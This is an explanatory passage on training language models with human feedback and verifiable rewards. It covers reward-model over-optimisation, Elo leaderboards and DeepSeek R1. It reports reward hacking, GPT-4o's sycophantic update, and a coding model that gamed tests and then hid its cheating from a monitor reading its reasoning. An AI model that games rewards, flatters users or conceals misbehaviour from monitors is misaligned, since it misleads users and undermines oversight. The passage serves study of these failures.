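The first two leads are nearly equal but mean different things. AlphaZero's 70 points come from finished games, whose results the rules determine. The 78 points for the summaries come from readers' choices. As with the warm and blunt replies in the earlier example, they could reflect either a slight preference that all readers share or a firm division between two groups.

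Votes also limit how far apart two ratings can be. If haste or personal taste always leads a quarter of voters to choose the weaker answer, no model can win more than 75% of its comparisons, which corresponds to a lead of 191 Elo points. A Go program can win almost every game against a much weaker opponent, so its lead has no such limit. The limit also makes predictions across a chain of comparisons unreliable. If A beats B and B beats C 75% of the time, the Elo formula predicts that A will beat C 90% of the time, but A can still win at most 75% of these voters' comparisons.

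Elo ratings from games have faults too. They depend on the choice of opponents, and a program can gain points by exploiting one rival's weakness without playing better against others. But a program still has to win games to gain points, whereas a language model can gain votes with a friendlier tone or neater formatting without giving more accurate answers, because most visitors won't check the facts.

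A public site is useful because developers can't train on its future prompts and its voters are numerous and new. But the voters are self-selected, and what they ask out of curiosity may have little in common with what a company's customers need. Selective publication can also exaggerate a model's rating. If a developer enters ten equally good versions of a model, and each rating has a standard error of 8 points, the highest rating will on average be about 12 points above the true level. Publishing only that rating would show the public a gain that doesn't exist. For a developer choosing between two models, votes on its own users' prompts are better evidence than a small difference on a public leaderboard.

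### Whether human judgement sets a ceiling

AlphaZero surpassed every human player because its reward did not depend on human opinion. The usual argument that a policy trained and tested on human judgement can also exceed the human level is that judging a text is easier than writing one. The summaries that people preferred to the human-written references suggest this.

The Atari and robot experiments also support this reply. Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a researcher's time. No person could have demonstrated the movement with a body like that, and the researchers knew of no obvious formula to reward it, but they could recognise a better attempt. In Enduro, all of Ibarz and colleagues' policies outscored the expert tester, including those trained on contractors' labels. A perfect imitator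 of the tester would only have matched his score. The evidence from Breakout is weaker. The policy averaged 85 to the tester's 38, but results varied widely between runs and depended on whether the policy discovered the tunnel behind the wall, which the tester never used.

A reward model can also be a better judge than the individuals it learned from. When Stiennon and colleagues used the majority choice of three labellers instead of a single labeller's choice, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. A reward model trained on thousands of choices averages over labellers in a similar way, though averaging can't remove a mistake that everyone makes. If the labellers' mistakes had been independent and the researchers always right, the majority would have agreed with the researchers 81% of the time. It fell short because the labellers shared some mistakes, the researchers made some,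 or both.

Judging an output is easier than producing it only if the judge can see what makes it good. Someone who has read a forum post can check a summary of it in a minute. Checking a legal argument or a long proof can take an expert as long as writing one, and a reader who doesn't check carefully will judge by how convincing the text sounds. Atari games can also be hard to judge. The contractors could follow Q\*bert when they played it themselves, but they couldn't follow clips of under two seconds well enough to teach a policy to beat the first level. A clip that short also can't show whether a move will help a minute later. In Go, the result of the game shows whether the moves worked, without anyone having to understand them.

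The ceiling is therefore the point at which judges can no longer tell which of two outputs is better, and policies approach it gradually. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, the best labellers agreed with the researchers about 85% of the time when one summary came from a person and the other from the supervised model. When both came from the same RLHF policy, the weakest labellers agreed with them about 65% of the time. Part of this difference comes from the labellers' skill, but the researchers' agreement with one another also fell between the two kinds of comparison, from about 80% to 65%. As a policy improves, more of its training pairs are hard to judge, and each label carries less information.

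Better human judgment can make these tests more reliable. The researchers agreed with one another about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, although some of that agreement may reflect deference rather than insight. Stiennon and colleagues also propose training AI systems to help people evaluate outputs that are hard to assess alone, for example by pointing out a flaw that a reader can then confirm. Confirming a flaw is usually easier than finding it, but this approach works less well for flaws that neither the person nor the assistant notices.

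## When a higher reward no longer means better text

A reward model learns from one collection of text but then scores text written by the policy, which is trained to get high scores. Some of the policy's text scores high because it is good and some because the reward model is mistaken, and training reinforces both. If training goes on long enough, most further gains in score come from the reward model's mistakes, so the text gets worse while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation. It is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

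### How a policy finds the reward model's errors

Human labels cover very little of what a language model can write. The 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries described earlier contain at most about 130,000 summaries. A kind of summary that the starting model writes once in a million attempts is probably not among them, so no label corrects the score the reward model gives it.

A score that is too low does limited damage, because the policy only avoids some good text, but training reinforces text that is scored too high. When the policy writes something a little like the overrated text, the advantage is positive, so the update makes such text more common in the next batch.

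An invented example shows how the strength of the KL penalty matters. Suppose the policy can write three summaries of a post. A is vague, B is accurate, and C adds a dramatic ending that isn't in the post. Their true values to a reader are 0, 1 and −2. The reward model has learned that readers like detail, so it scores them 0, 1 and 2, and only C's score is wrong. The reference model writes C once in a hundred attempts. The table applies the earlier formula for the best policy under a penalty of strength β, which weights each summary's reference probability by exp(score/β).

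| | A | B | C | Average score | Average true value | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0 |
| β = 1 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.13 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| β = 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 1.78 | −1.36 | 3.28 |

With the strong penalty (β = 1), the policy mostly moves from A to B, which is better for the reader. With the weak one (β = 0.2), it writes C 79% of the time, and the summaries are far worse than before training even though the score has more than quadrupled. At β = 0.5, summary quality has already begun to fall, but a developer who saw only the score would think training was going well.

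### What happened to the Reddit summaries

Stiennon and colleagues observed the same rise and fall with human judges. They trained a series of policies against an early version of their reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and had labellers compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Policies that stayed fairly close to the supervised model improved on it, but those that moved further away got worse, although the reward model predicted continued improvement. Eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

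The researchers published samples from a policy with a KL divergence of 250 nats from the supervised model. Over about 50 tokens, that is 5 nats per token, so the policy was typically about 150 times as likely as the supervised model to choose each token it wrote. Its summary of a post about a broken fridge begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" In nearly all the samples, somebody stubbornly does something, a compromise has failed, the situation is "negatively effecting" the writer's life, and the summary closes with "pls halp".

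The summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts. The formula plausibly arose because a good summary of a request for advice often names the problem, what the writer has tried and what the writer wants. The reward model had learned to reward signs of these elements, and the policy learned to include those signs whether or not the post contained the elements themselves.

### A stand-in for the human judge

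Measuring the whole curve with people would take an enormous number of votes, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They used it to compare 100,000 pairs of completions and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those comparisons. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and used the gold model to score the results.

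They tried both best-of-n sampling, which picks the completion with the highest proxy score out of n, and reinforcement learning with PPO. In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. Two simple formulas fitted the curves well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

R is the gold score, with the starting policy at 0, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. α and β are fitted to the curves. This β is different from the strength of the KL penalty, which the researchers set to zero in most runs. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and the reinforcement learning curve at d = exp(α/β − 1).

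The following values come from invented coefficients of α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, and α = 0.6 and β = 0.2 for reinforcement learning.

| KL in nats | d | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.20 | 0.92 |
| 9 | 3 | 1.20 | 1.14 |
| 25 | 5 | 0.00 | 1.39 |
| 100 | 10 | – | 1.39 |
| 400 | 20 | – | 0.02 |

Here best-of-n peaks at a KL of about 6 and reinforcement learning at about 55, with a gold score of 1.48. This resembles the real curves, in which reinforcement learning needed far more KL both to improve the text and to make it worse. Many of the changes reinforcement learning makes to the policy add to the KL without affecting either score, so KL values can't be compared directly between the two methods. Best-of-n is also limited in practice by the number of samples it needs. Its KL is log n − (n − 1)/n, which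 is 5.9 for 1,000 samples and 10.0 for 60,000, and a KL of 25 would take about 200 billion samples per prompt.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had seen results only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably doesn't hold at the very start of training.

### Why the curve turns down

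Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the true value plus independent noise, where both the true value and the noise are normally distributed and the noise has a third of the variance of the true value. Completions that score one point higher then have a true value that is, on average, 1/(1 + 1/3), or 0.75, of a point higher. More optimisation therefore always raises the true value, though by less than it raises the score. Gao and colleagues associate this kind of shortfall with α, which is smaller than the slope of the proxy score.

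The true score falls only if the relation between the reward model's score and quality changes as the policy moves away from the labelled text. Length is a typical example. If longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy then writes answers far longer than any the labellers saw. The researchers think such errors account for most of the β term.

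One question from the best-of-n runs illustrates these errors. It asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on the proxy and 0.48 on the gold model. Out of 100, the top answer described a tornado and scored 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. Out of 30,000, the top answer said that a pothole lets water into its cavity and damages passing vehicles. It scored 0.95 on the proxy and 0.55 on the gold model. The gold model also makes errors, since it scored the pothole above the sponge, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

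### Larger reward models and more labels

Optimizing against a larger proxy raised the gold score more before it began to fall. In the reinforcement learning runs, α was nearly the same for all proxy sizes, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so the gold score peaked later and higher. The size of the policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion because it started better, but both peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

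More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a loss of 0.693. Adding new comparisons helped more than repeating old ones. One pass through 2,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.686, and four passes through the same 2,000 brought it to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons brought it to 0.655.

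Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the average gain in true reward can't exceed

σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the spread of true quality among responses, K is the KL allowed, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible responses that could answer a given prompt. The reasoning treats training as picking the best of many random draws with the help of noisy comparisons. The best of m draws from a normal distribution improves only with the square root of log m, and M comparisons can involve at most 2M responses.

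With p = 0.01 and 100,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 7.6, so any KL beyond 7.6 nats adds nothing to the possible gain. A million comparisons would raise this limit to 9.9 nats but increase the possible gain by only 14%. A developer who lets the policy move further therefore also needs many more labels, and the return on them diminishes quickly. Aouad and colleagues tested the formula on best-of-n sampling and on direct reweighting of a policy's outputs, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. Policy-gradient training uses more KL for the same improvement, so a developer can't use the formula to decide when to stop it.

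Over-optimisation can also occur without a separate reward model. Direct alignment algorithms train the policy on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the logarithmic formula fits their results too, with win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve.

### Wrong labels and wrong generalisation

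All these experiments measure how much a reward model differs from the judge who supplied its labels. The judge's labels may also differ from what the developer wants. More labels from the same judge can reduce the first error but not the second, so it helps to know which one caused a given failure.

The 2017 Atari experiments include a clear failure to generalise. When Christiano and colleagues gathered labels only at the start of training, their Pong program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. Anyone watching the game could see the failure, because the program kept the ball in play in extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. Early clips show the program missing the ball, so the labels presumably trained the reward model to penalise misses but contained little about winning a point.

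Ziegler and colleagues' summarisers failed because the labellers liked copied sentences. The summarisers copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. They still beat the human reference summaries in the labellers' votes, so the researchers found the problem only when they read the summaries and counted the copied sentences.

Length bias can come from either source. Labellers may prefer longer answers because these contain more information, and the reward model then exaggerates the preference, as Stiennon and colleagues' did. Formatting has a similar effect. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, deleted the headers, bold type and list markers from 18,537 responses and changed nothing else. The reward model's score fell by almost half a standard deviation. The policies trained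 on this reward model used about 16 headers or bold phrases and 15 list markers per response.

OpenAI's reversed-sign accident, described in the discussion of the KL penalty, belongs to neither group, because the reward model scored the text correctly. But over-optimisation and a programming error can look alike from the outside, because in both cases training steadily moves the text towards something nobody wanted.

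In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and endorsed their doubtful plans. OpenAI explained in a post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early view was that this and other changes had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The update did well in automatic tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. As with the copied sentences, people voted for the fault, so counting more votes wouldn't have revealed it.

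### Exploited scores in games

A game's score can be misleading too. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*, a December 2016 post by OpenAI, describes a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The player earns points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The program found a lagoon where it could drive in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the race, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

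The game had counted every point correctly. The mistake was the developers' assumption that a high score would mean a well-driven race, which is like assuming that users' thumbs-up ratings mean good advice. The emulator would still award the same points for the same manoeuvre after a billion frames. A reward model can add a second error by giving a high score to text that the labellers would reject at a glance.

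In Go, neither problem arises as long as the aim is to win, because the reward is the goal itself rather than an estimate of it. If the aim were to give beginners a pleasant opponent, winning would be a poor reward.

### Stopping early and penalising harder

The simplest remedy is to stop training near the peak. A developer saves copies of the policy at intervals, has people or a separate judge compare their outputs, and keeps the best copy. Exact timing may not matter much. In the table of invented values, reinforcement learning peaks at a gold score of 1.48 at a KL of 55, and still scores 1.39 at a KL of 100. Early stopping prevents the decline but doesn't provide the gains that a better reward model would have, and choosing the best copy depends on how accurately the judge compares them.

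Gao and colleagues tested a KL penalty, which pulls the policy back throughout training. For a given KL, runs with the penalty reached higher proxy scores than runs without it, but no higher gold scores. The penalty only made the policy settle earlier, much as stopping training early would have done. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

The penalty also acts late and more weakly than theory predicts. Wang, Zhang and colleagues took trained policies, switched them to a reward model that favoured formatting more strongly, and continued training with the penalty's β set to 0.0025, 0.005 or 0.01. At first, formatting increased about equally fast at all three values. It later levelled off, and the final increase was 47% smaller with the largest β than with the smallest. The formula for the best policy predicts that it would be 75% smaller, since the largest β is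 four times the smallest. A developer who doubles β therefore shouldn't expect to halve the damage, and will see almost no difference in a short trial.

Penalising a specific fault doesn't always reduce over-optimisation. In the experiments with direct alignment algorithms, correcting for length changed the results but didn't help with over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

### Ensembles and robust training

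Reward models trained separately are likely to agree about familiar text and disagree about unfamiliar text. An ensemble uses this disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Suppose three reward models score one answer at 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9, and score another at 4, 1 and 1. Both answers average 2.0, but the variance is 0.007 for the first and 2 for the second. If the reward is the average minus half the variance, the first answer gets just under 2.0 and the second gets 1.0.

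Some experiments modelled on Gao and colleagues' set-up found ensembles effective, even with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong, but a more recent comparison did not. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters by several methods and scored it with a separate, larger reward model. The table shows each method at its best point, with scores given as improvements over the starting policy.

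| Method | Gold score at its peak | Training score at that point | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| Ensemble, average | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
| Ensemble, average minus disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| Robust to the worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |
| Robust to the worst-case regret | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |

Both ensembles did worse than ordinary PPO. An ensemble can't help with an error that all its members share, such as overrating long answers. Shared errors are likely if the members start from similar language models and learn from the same labels. An ensemble also takes more memory and computation, since each completion needs several scores.

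The methods in the last two rows are meant to account for errors in a single reward model. Suppose answers A and B score 1.0 and 0.8, and the developer believes that the errors in these scores add up to at most 0.5. One approach maximises the reward in the worst case. The error could fall on whichever answer the policy writes more often, so the safest policy here writes each answer half the time, even though A scored higher.

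The other approach minimises regret, which is how much better the developer could have done with another policy under the same true rewards. If the policy always writes A and B is really worth 1.3, the regret is 0.3. The smallest worst-case regret in this example is 0.21, for a policy that hedges but still uses the ranking, writing A 70% of the time and B 30%. In training, the method adds a bonus for answers that score well but that the policy rarely writes, and it assumes larger errors as the KL grows.

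The regret method had the highest gold score, but its training score still overstated the improvement by 1.10 points. The comparison also comes from the method's inventors, who tuned its settings using a stronger reward model. A developer couldn't do this without a more reliable way to judge text than the reward model used for training.

### Fresh labels

The other main remedy is to collect new comparisons of the text the policy now writes and retrain the reward model on them. The labels then cover the kind of text the policy has moved towards, including whatever the old reward model overrated. The Pong experiments tested this by comparing labelling throughout training with labelling only at the start.

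Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate that if a developer splits a distance d into k rounds and retrains the reward model before each, the gold score ends up βd log k higher than after a single run. In the table of invented values, a single run to d = 10 reached 1.39. Two rounds of d = 5 would each add 1.39, for a total of 2.78. The estimate is optimistic because it assumes that every round is as productive as the first and that the distances add up. It also can't hold for an unlimited number of rounds.

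Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested repeated rounds of RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), again with a simulated judge. Over-optimisation decreased from round to round, but each round also brought smaller gains. Restarting each round from the original policy was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

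Fresh labels also repeat the labellers' mistakes. Ziegler and colleagues' summarisers learned to copy sentences even though labelling continued throughout their training.

### Forecasting the effect of a new reward model

A developer who finds a fault in a reward model can retrain it on more data or change how it scores a particular feature, but usually learns whether the change worked only after another training run. Wang, Zhang and colleagues propose a way to predict the effect of the change using only samples from the current policy. The developer draws about 16 responses to each prompt, scores them with the old and new reward models, and checks whether the responses whose scores rise tend to have more or less of a given feature.

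For example, suppose four responses contain 0, 2, 4 and 10 list markers, and the new reward model changes their scores by 0.1, 0, −0.1 and −0.4. The averages are 4 markers and −0.1 points. Multiplying each response's two deviations from these averages, then averaging the products, gives a covariance of −0.7, so the forecast is that the policy will use fewer list markers. The same method can forecast over-optimisation if the feature is the gap between the training score and a better judge's score.

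The researchers fixed their forecasts before starting 54 training runs with deliberately altered reward models. They forecast whether the policy would use more or less of four features: headers and bold type, list markers, closing summaries, and lists of external resources. The forecast direction was correct in all 20 cases where it was the same for every starting policy. The forecasts explained 82% of the size of the changes in headers, list markers and length after about 200 steps.

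The forecasts of over-optimisation didn't last as long. Over steps 20 to 30, they ranked the altered reward models almost perfectly by how much the gap grew or shrank, with a rank correlation of 0.94. By steps 160 to 200 the correlation was −0.77, so the order had largely reversed. A 30-step trial run would have misled a developer in the same way. But the order held for three real upgrades, in which the researchers replaced a reward model trained on 3,000 comparisons with ones trained on 20,000 or 80,000. All three upgrades reduced the gap, and the one to 80,000 comparisons reduced it most. The experiments used a policy with only 1.7 billion parameters, and it isn't known how long such forecasts hold for larger policies.

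### Warning signs during a run

The clearest sign of over-optimisation is a training score that rises while independent judgements of the text don't improve. With 400 human votes, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about five percentage points either way, so a small decline between two checkpoints can go undetected. Because human votes take work to collect, developers can use a separate reward model or a language model for frequent checks and save human votes for a few checkpoints.

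Someone who watches only the training score can miss a problem completely. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues' runs, the late reversal came almost entirely from changes in the gold score, while the original reward model's score moved by at most 0.02 standard deviations.

| What to track | What should cause concern |
|---|---|
| Votes, or a separate judge's scores, for successive checkpoints | They level off or fall while the training score rises |
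| KL from the reference model | It keeps growing without any gain in the votes |
| Length, headers, lists, copied sentences and praise for the user | One of them rises steadily across unrelated prompts |
| Share of answers that reach the length limit | It climbs. In two groups of Wang, Zhang and colleagues' runs it reached 30% and 48% |
| Opening and closing phrases | The same wording appears in answers to different prompts |
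| Disagreement between separately trained reward models | It grows as training continues |
| The highest-scoring completions in each batch | A careful reader can't see why they scored so well |

Under all three real upgrades, answers became longer and more heavily formatted, yet the gold score rose, so a change in one feature isn't proof of a fault. A developer who sees such a change should have people compare answers with and without the feature before penalising it.

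Somebody also has to be able to act on the warnings. During the run with the reversed sign, the labellers were rating the faulty text but could not stop the training. Ziegler and colleagues later suggested something like the cord on Toyota's assembly lines, which any worker can pull to halt production.

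## When a checking program can replace the reward model

Over-optimisation happens because a reward model only estimates how good a text is. For some tasks, a program can check the answer, so the developer doesn't need an estimate. Researchers call the result of this check a verifiable reward, and they call training on it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, much like a win or a loss in Go.

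In mathematics, the model is prompted to put its final answer in a box, and the checking program compares it with an answer key. In programming, the program runs the model's code on a set of tests. A model can also write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, which lets a program check every step. However, comparing final answers doesn't catch bad reasoning that happens to end in the right number, and tests cover only the inputs somebody chose. A proof checker verifies all the reasoning, but not whether the formal statement means what its author intended.

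A checker can also reject correct answers. If it only compares strings, it will reject "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2". *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek used SymPy, an algebra program that can recognise equal expressions, to compare mathematical answers when selecting solutions for one of its training sets.

### One problem, sixteen answers

Suppose the prompt is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, and 6 numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 47. The policy writes 16 solutions. In three of them it subtracts the overlap and answers 47, and in the other 13 it doesn't and answers 53. The checker gives each of the three correct solutions a reward of 1 and each of the others a reward of 0.

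GRPO compares each reward with the group's average. Here the mean reward is 3/16, or 0.19, and the standard deviation is 0.39, so each correct solution gets an advantage of 2.08 and each wrong one gets −0.48. Where all 16 solutions begin the same way, for example by counting the multiples of 3, the advantages cancel, as in the earlier example with four summaries. The update therefore mainly affects the subtraction, where the solutions diverge.

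In a toy policy with two logits, one for subtracting the overlap and one for forgetting to subtract it, one update with a step size of 0.5 raises the probability of a correct solution from 19% to 25%.

| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.87 | −0.26 |
| 3 | 2.08 | −0.48 |
| 8 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | 0.26 | −3.87 |
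| 16 | 0 | – |

If all 16 answers to a prompt are wrong, or all are right, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. This happens often with both hard and easy problems. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, 85% of its groups of 16 contain no correct answer.

Training can sometimes still update the policy when all 16 answers are wrong. If the developer adds a second reward, for example for following a format, the wrong answers can differ in total reward. The developer can also give wrong answers −1 and not subtract the average. The update then lowers the probability of all 16 answers, which moves probability to answers the policy hasn't tried.

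### What DeepSeek trained, and with which rewards

DeepSeek trained two models this way. The first, R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without any example answers, because the researchers suspected that human-written reasoning would limit what the model tried. It received two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct result and one for putting its reasoning between designated tags. Neither depended on how the model reasoned.

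DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning because it had seen policies exploit them. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) add a practical reason in the *Nature* version of their paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Unlike an answer key, a reward model needs retraining as the policy changes, which takes a lot of computing and complicates the whole process.

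Each of R1-Zero's 10,400 training updates used 16 answers to each of 32 questions. That makes about 5.3 million answers, a quarter of the number of games AlphaZero played to learn Go. On the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. On the hardest of the five levels in the MATH benchmark, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

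The model also wrote much longer solutions. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent, although the model was not rewarded for using them. Part of the gain came from letting it write longer solutions. When the researchers doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens after 8,200 updates, both accuracy and length jumped.

The AIME questions were public before July 2024, when the base model's training data ends, so memorisation might explain some of the score. DeepSeek removed texts that shared ten-word sequences with test questions, but acknowledges that this doesn't catch paraphrases. R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on the 2024 Chinese high-school olympiad, which is a better test because it took place after that date.

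R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. For the second model, R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples and then applied reinforcement learning with rewards from programs. DeepSeek used the resulting model to produce correct solutions, added examples of writing and other tasks, and fine-tuned on the combined set of about 800,000 examples. The last stage of reinforcement learning used programs to reward reasoning tasks and learned reward models for general requests.

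One of these reward models scored helpfulness. Its labels came from another DeepSeek model, V3, which compared each pair of responses four times, with the two responses in random order. The researchers kept 66,000 pairs with a clear preference and balanced the lengths of the chosen and rejected responses. The helpfulness model scored only the final answer, to avoid interfering with the reasoning. A second reward model, trained on 106,000 examples marked safe or unsafe, scored the reasoning too.

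The table shows the effect of the last stage.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1 before the last stage | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, % correct | 77.9 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Codeforces, programming rating | 1,444 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| IF-Eval, % of instructions followed | 46.6 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, % of comparisons won | 24.7 | 62.1 | 87.6 |
| ArenaHard, % of comparisons won | 53.6 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

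R1-Zero had already reached nearly the final AIME score with rewards from programs alone. The last stage mostly improved scores on AlpacaEval and ArenaHard, in which GPT-4 compares answers to general requests. These two gains may be somewhat inflated, because V3 labeled the training data for the helpfulness reward model using ArenaHard's prompt format. The policy may partly have learned to produce answers that a judge with those instructions rates highly.

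DeepSeek also published a case of the failure it wanted to avoid. In a run with the helpfulness reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces problems fell. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, argues that DeepSeek could add preference rewards only because the earlier training stages had made the model's reasoning solid.

### Karpathy's remark, two years later

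Karpathy's remark, described earlier, was that nobody had shown true reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain and at scale. R1 settled the question of scale, and many researchers built on it. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), an outside researcher, Sun, calls the model "quite influential" and connects it with almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning in language models.

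Developers have extended checkable rewards to more tasks, but Guo and colleagues write that reliable rewards are hard to construct for tasks such as writing. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* makes a similar point about human preferences.

### Where the likeness to games ends

AlphaZero needed only the rules of Go to produce 21 million different games. A program that checks mathematics answers doesn't produce the problems, so somebody has to supply both problems and answers. DeepSeek's collection had 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming-competition problems, 8,000 software bugs with tests, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. It left out mathematical proofs because they were too difficult to check automatically. Some of the logic problems came from programs that generate a puzzle together with its solution. Such programs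 are the closest equivalent to a game's endless supply of positions, but they work only for problems with a simple structure.

Self-play also keeps the difficulty right because the opponent improves along with the player, whereas a fixed set of problems becomes too easy. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes through the MATH training problems, with eight attempts at each problem. The share of problems it solved in at least seven of the eight attempts rose from 16% at first to 64% by the end. After the fifth pass, its success rate on the training problems rose from 69% to 77%, but its success rate on new problems stayed at about 72%.

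A checker is also easier to fool than the rules of Go. In a multiple-choice question with four options, a random guess earns the full reward a quarter of the time, and the update then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the guess. Open answers are harder to guess, but models still sometimes guess them correctly. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, read the solutions to problems that their models solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the trained model reached the right answer to 25 such problems, and for 23 of them at least one solution was valid. On the AIME, this was true of four problems out of six. Lucky answers are therefore uncommon overall but make up a larger share of the successes on the hardest problems.

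Programming offers more opportunities to cheat, because the model writes the code that the tests run. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) that a model in training had learned to make tests pass without solving the problems. A second model detected much of this cheating by reading the first model's reasoning. But when the researchers penalised reasoning that revealed cheating, the first model learned to cheat without revealing it in its reasoning.

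Better tests let fewer wrong programs pass. For about 7,700 competition problems, DeepSeek had a language model write programs that generate test cases. The researchers threw out any test that a known correct solution failed, then kept those that exposed known wrong solutions. These tests catch the mistakes that earlier programmers made, but a policy trained against the tests for thousands of steps may find mistakes they miss.

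### New abilities, or better use of old ones

AlphaZero's skill at Go clearly came from its training. With language models, researchers dispute whether RLVR adds abilities or only makes the model use existing ones more reliably. Much of the argument concerns a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

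A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a pass@1 of 2% but a pass@256 of 99.4%, because it needs to succeed only once in 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues treat pass@k at large k as the limit of what a model can solve. They found that trained models did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. The pattern held in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The table shows results, in per cent, for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, during training on 2,000 competition problems.

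| Updates | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Part of the early rise in pass@1 probably came from learning the answer format, because the base model had no examples and often formatted its answers badly. The fall in pass@256 is more surprising, since it occurred even on the training problems.

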